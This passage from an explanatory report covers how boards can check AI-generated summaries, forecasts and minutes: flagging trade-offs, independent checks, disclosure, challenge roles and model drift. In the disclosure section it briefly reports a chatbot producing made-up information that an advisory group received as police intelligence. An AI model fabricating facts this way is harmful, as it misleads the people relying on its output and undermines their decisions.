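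Seck also built the system and chose the 11 cases from a set of 26 to expose the weaknesses the system was designed to fix. The paper acknowledges that the sample is too small for reliable accuracy figures. The study is a good reason to test flagging on board papers before relying on it.

### The cost of flagging too much

A system that flags everything makes no silent errors, but it saves no work. Cognitive Core flagged five of the nine cases it had got right. Suppose a board tool flagged the same share of sound papers, and five of the board's 100 papers a year contained a material error. The tool would flag about 58 papers a year, the five with errors and 53 sound ones.

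Checking all 58 papers at three hours each would take 174 hours. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in about 11 papers out of 12, and would probably start to skim. If they caught only 60% of the five errors, two would still reach the board with a reviewer's approval.

A more selective tool might flag 80% of the faulty papers and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers would have about 14 papers to check, which would take about 40 hours. If having fewer papers to check let them catch 90% of the errors in those papers, one or two of the five faulty papers would reach the board. These rates are invented, but the example shows why a board should decide how many checks it can do well and use them first on its critical decision points.

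### Reading the original and checking by another route

Reading the full paper is the most direct protection against an omission in the summary. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) and the Governance Institute of Australia suggest in *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025) that directors use AI summaries only to find their way around a paper.

Human readers miss things too, and their time is limited. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* quotes the Australian regulator's chair as saying that board packs run from 200 to 900 pages. At two minutes a page, 900 pages would take 30 hours. Every director still has a duty to read the papers, but the board's chair can assign one director to read each critical item slowly, with its appendices.

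A check protects against shared errors only if it uses a different source or method. To check patient numbers for the clinics, someone could phone the seller or count a sample of appointments. A second AI system is a much weaker check than either. For the safety reports, a nurse could read 30 raw incident reports chosen at random and see whether the summary covers the dangers they describe.

In Dotto's survey, 46 of 73 governance professionals said their organisation has a person audit AI-generated content. This is encouraging, but their answers don't show whether that person opens the sources or just reads the text for obvious mistakes.

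### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

AICD recommends that directors give their views before anyone prompts an AI tool in the meeting. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people hear pulls their own estimates towards it.

The evidence suggests that AI advice can sway directors even if they form a view first. In the Nvidia experiment, executives made their own forecasts before they consulted ChatGPT, and they still became more optimistic afterwards. But a written first view shows how far the advice moved each director, and the chair can then ask which new fact justified the change. This takes only a few minutes, but the secretary has to keep the AI summary off the front page so that directors don't read it before they have formed a view.

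### Disclosing AI use in board papers

Disclosing the use of AI addresses the problem in the West Midlands Police case, where an advisory group received information made up by a chatbot as if it were police intelligence. Lumsden says boards need to know why staff used AI, how they tested it, where it flagged anomalies or people overrode it, and who is responsible for the output.

A useful note might read: "An AI tool drafted section 3 from the seller's accounts. The finance manager checked every figure against the accounts, but nobody has checked the claims about competitors." The last clause is the most valuable because directors can act on it. A standard line such as "AI may have assisted with this paper" would soon appear on every paper, and directors would learn nothing from it.

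Disclosure can also backfire if it makes directors distrust a sound forecast. It depends on authors knowing and admitting what they used, and most of Dotto's respondents said that people in their organisations use unapproved AI at least occasionally. There seems to be no experiment on whether such notes help boards catch errors.

### Giving someone the job of objecting

An assigned challenger is a remedy for premature agreement and for questions that assume the answer. But the research on intelligence analysts showed that a devil's advocate can leave people more confident in the view they already preferred.

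Challenge can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one of Seck's cases, Cognitive Core correctly proposed a split decision, but its challenge step rejected this and the revised answer was wrong. A second challenge rejected the revised answer too, and the system then sent the case to a person. The repeated disagreement was still a useful warning. A board should likewise treat an objection as a reason to look again, without assuming that the objector is right.

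AI can also play this role. AICD describes a strategy day at Women for Election, an Australian organisation, where an AI model built on its past papers and plans argued against the board's positions. It pointed out patterns that people had overlooked and helped them resist groupthink, but its replies interrupted the conversation and its spoken answers were distracting. This was a single pilot with a skilled facilitator and no comparison group. Whoever takes the role should be able to delay the vote, because a warning that the chief executive could ignore would not have helped Krafton.

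### Minutes that keep the tool's analysis separate

Minutes that record the tool's forecast separately from the directors' reasons can keep a caveat from disappearing after the vote. For the depot closure, they might read: "The tool forecast a saving of £2 million a year if volumes stay above 40,000 parcels a week and the nearby site renews its lease. The directors approved the closure because they judged both conditions likely, and asked for a report if either changes." Later readers, and AI systems that draw on old minutes, then have a record that the saving was a conditional forecast.

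The AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia advise boards to record their main reasons, any significant questions to management and the replies. They add that a minute recording that the board "noted" a key risk is unlikely to persuade a court that directors engaged with it. They don't suggest separating the tool's analysis from the directors' reasons, and nobody seems to have tested whether separating them improves decisions. They also warn that too much detail can be as unhelpful as too little, so a sentence or two on the tool is enough.

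### What the professional guidance covers

The AICD guide has some standing in Australia because, according to AICD, Justice Lee said in the Star case that it was worth "close reading". In Britain, the main new guidance is the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *Digital Boardroom Governance*, published in November 2026. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) draws on it and adds the firm's own advice.

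| | AICD | Chartered Governance Institute, with Clifford Chance's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How directors use AI before, during and after meetings | How boards manage papers, recordings, transcripts and other meeting information |
| AI summaries of papers | No substitute for reading the board pack | Directors should not upload papers to personal AI tools |
| AI in meetings | Directors speak first; avoid tools that nobody has tested or whose output nobody can verify on the spot | Tell people in advance what the tool will record; turn it off for sensitive items |
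| Records | List AI use by management, committees and the board in a register | Approved minutes are the official record; check AI drafts for omissions and lost context |

AICD covers the quality of advice more fully, while the British guidance is stronger on confidentiality and records. Neither AICD nor Clifford Chance explains how to measure a tool's error rate, says how many errors a board should tolerate, or ranks decisions by the harm that wrong advice could do. Clifford Chance lists mergers and cyber incidents among the items that may need restrictions on AI, but its concern is sensitive information. A board following either approach could easily overlook a routine safety report.

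AICD also seems too relaxed about groupthink. It points out that the same tool will probably give directors different outputs, even for similar prompts, but outputs that are worded differently can still share an error.

Advice on deleting records may conflict with learning from mistakes. Clifford Chance recommends deleting AI transcripts and summaries of a meeting once the board has approved the minutes, unless the company has to preserve them, for example for litigation. That makes sense for a transcript, but if the company also deletes the prompt and output behind a critical paper, nobody will be able to trace an error found a year later. Dotto's report recommends that organisations be able to trace AI outputs to their sources, prompts and versions. A board could ask its lawyers for a longer retention period for the prompts and outputs behind critical papers alone.

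Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) recommends that American boards adopt a policy covering approved tools, access, human validation and deletion. It also advises directors to test AI output and treat it as one input among several. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, has gone further. Bolton reports that it built its own AI tool for the board and required all directors to complete training, including on how to evaluate AI output critically, before using the tool.

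### When to redo the map

A map can go out of date even if the company changes nothing, because the vendor may update the model. Dotto lists "silent model drift", an unnoticed change in how a system behaves, among the failures that organisations should expect. The secretary should ask the vendor for notice of updates and record the model version used for each critical paper.

An update doesn't change how much harm a bad decision would do, so the board needn't start again from the beginning.

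| What changes | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model, or staff rewrite the prompt | The planted-error and reversed-question tests for every item that uses the tool |
| Staff connect the tool to new documents | The checks for outdated sources, and any replays whose outcomes the documents reveal |
| The director who read the originals leaves | The estimate of how many errors people catch |
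| The board faces a new kind of decision | The whole assessment for that item |
| Someone finds a serious error at a point the map didn't mark | The ranking, starting with similar items |

Keeping the same 30 test cases makes updates easier to judge. Suppose the old version failed three of them, and the new one fails the same three and five more. If the update had made the tool neither better nor worse, each changed result would be as likely to be an improvement as a setback, and all five would be setbacks only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Staff should therefore go back to the old version or stop using the tool for critical papers until they find the cause.

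The secretary should replace some of the cases every year. If staff keep adjusting their prompts until the tool passes the same 30 cases, it may do well on those but no better than before on next month's board pack.
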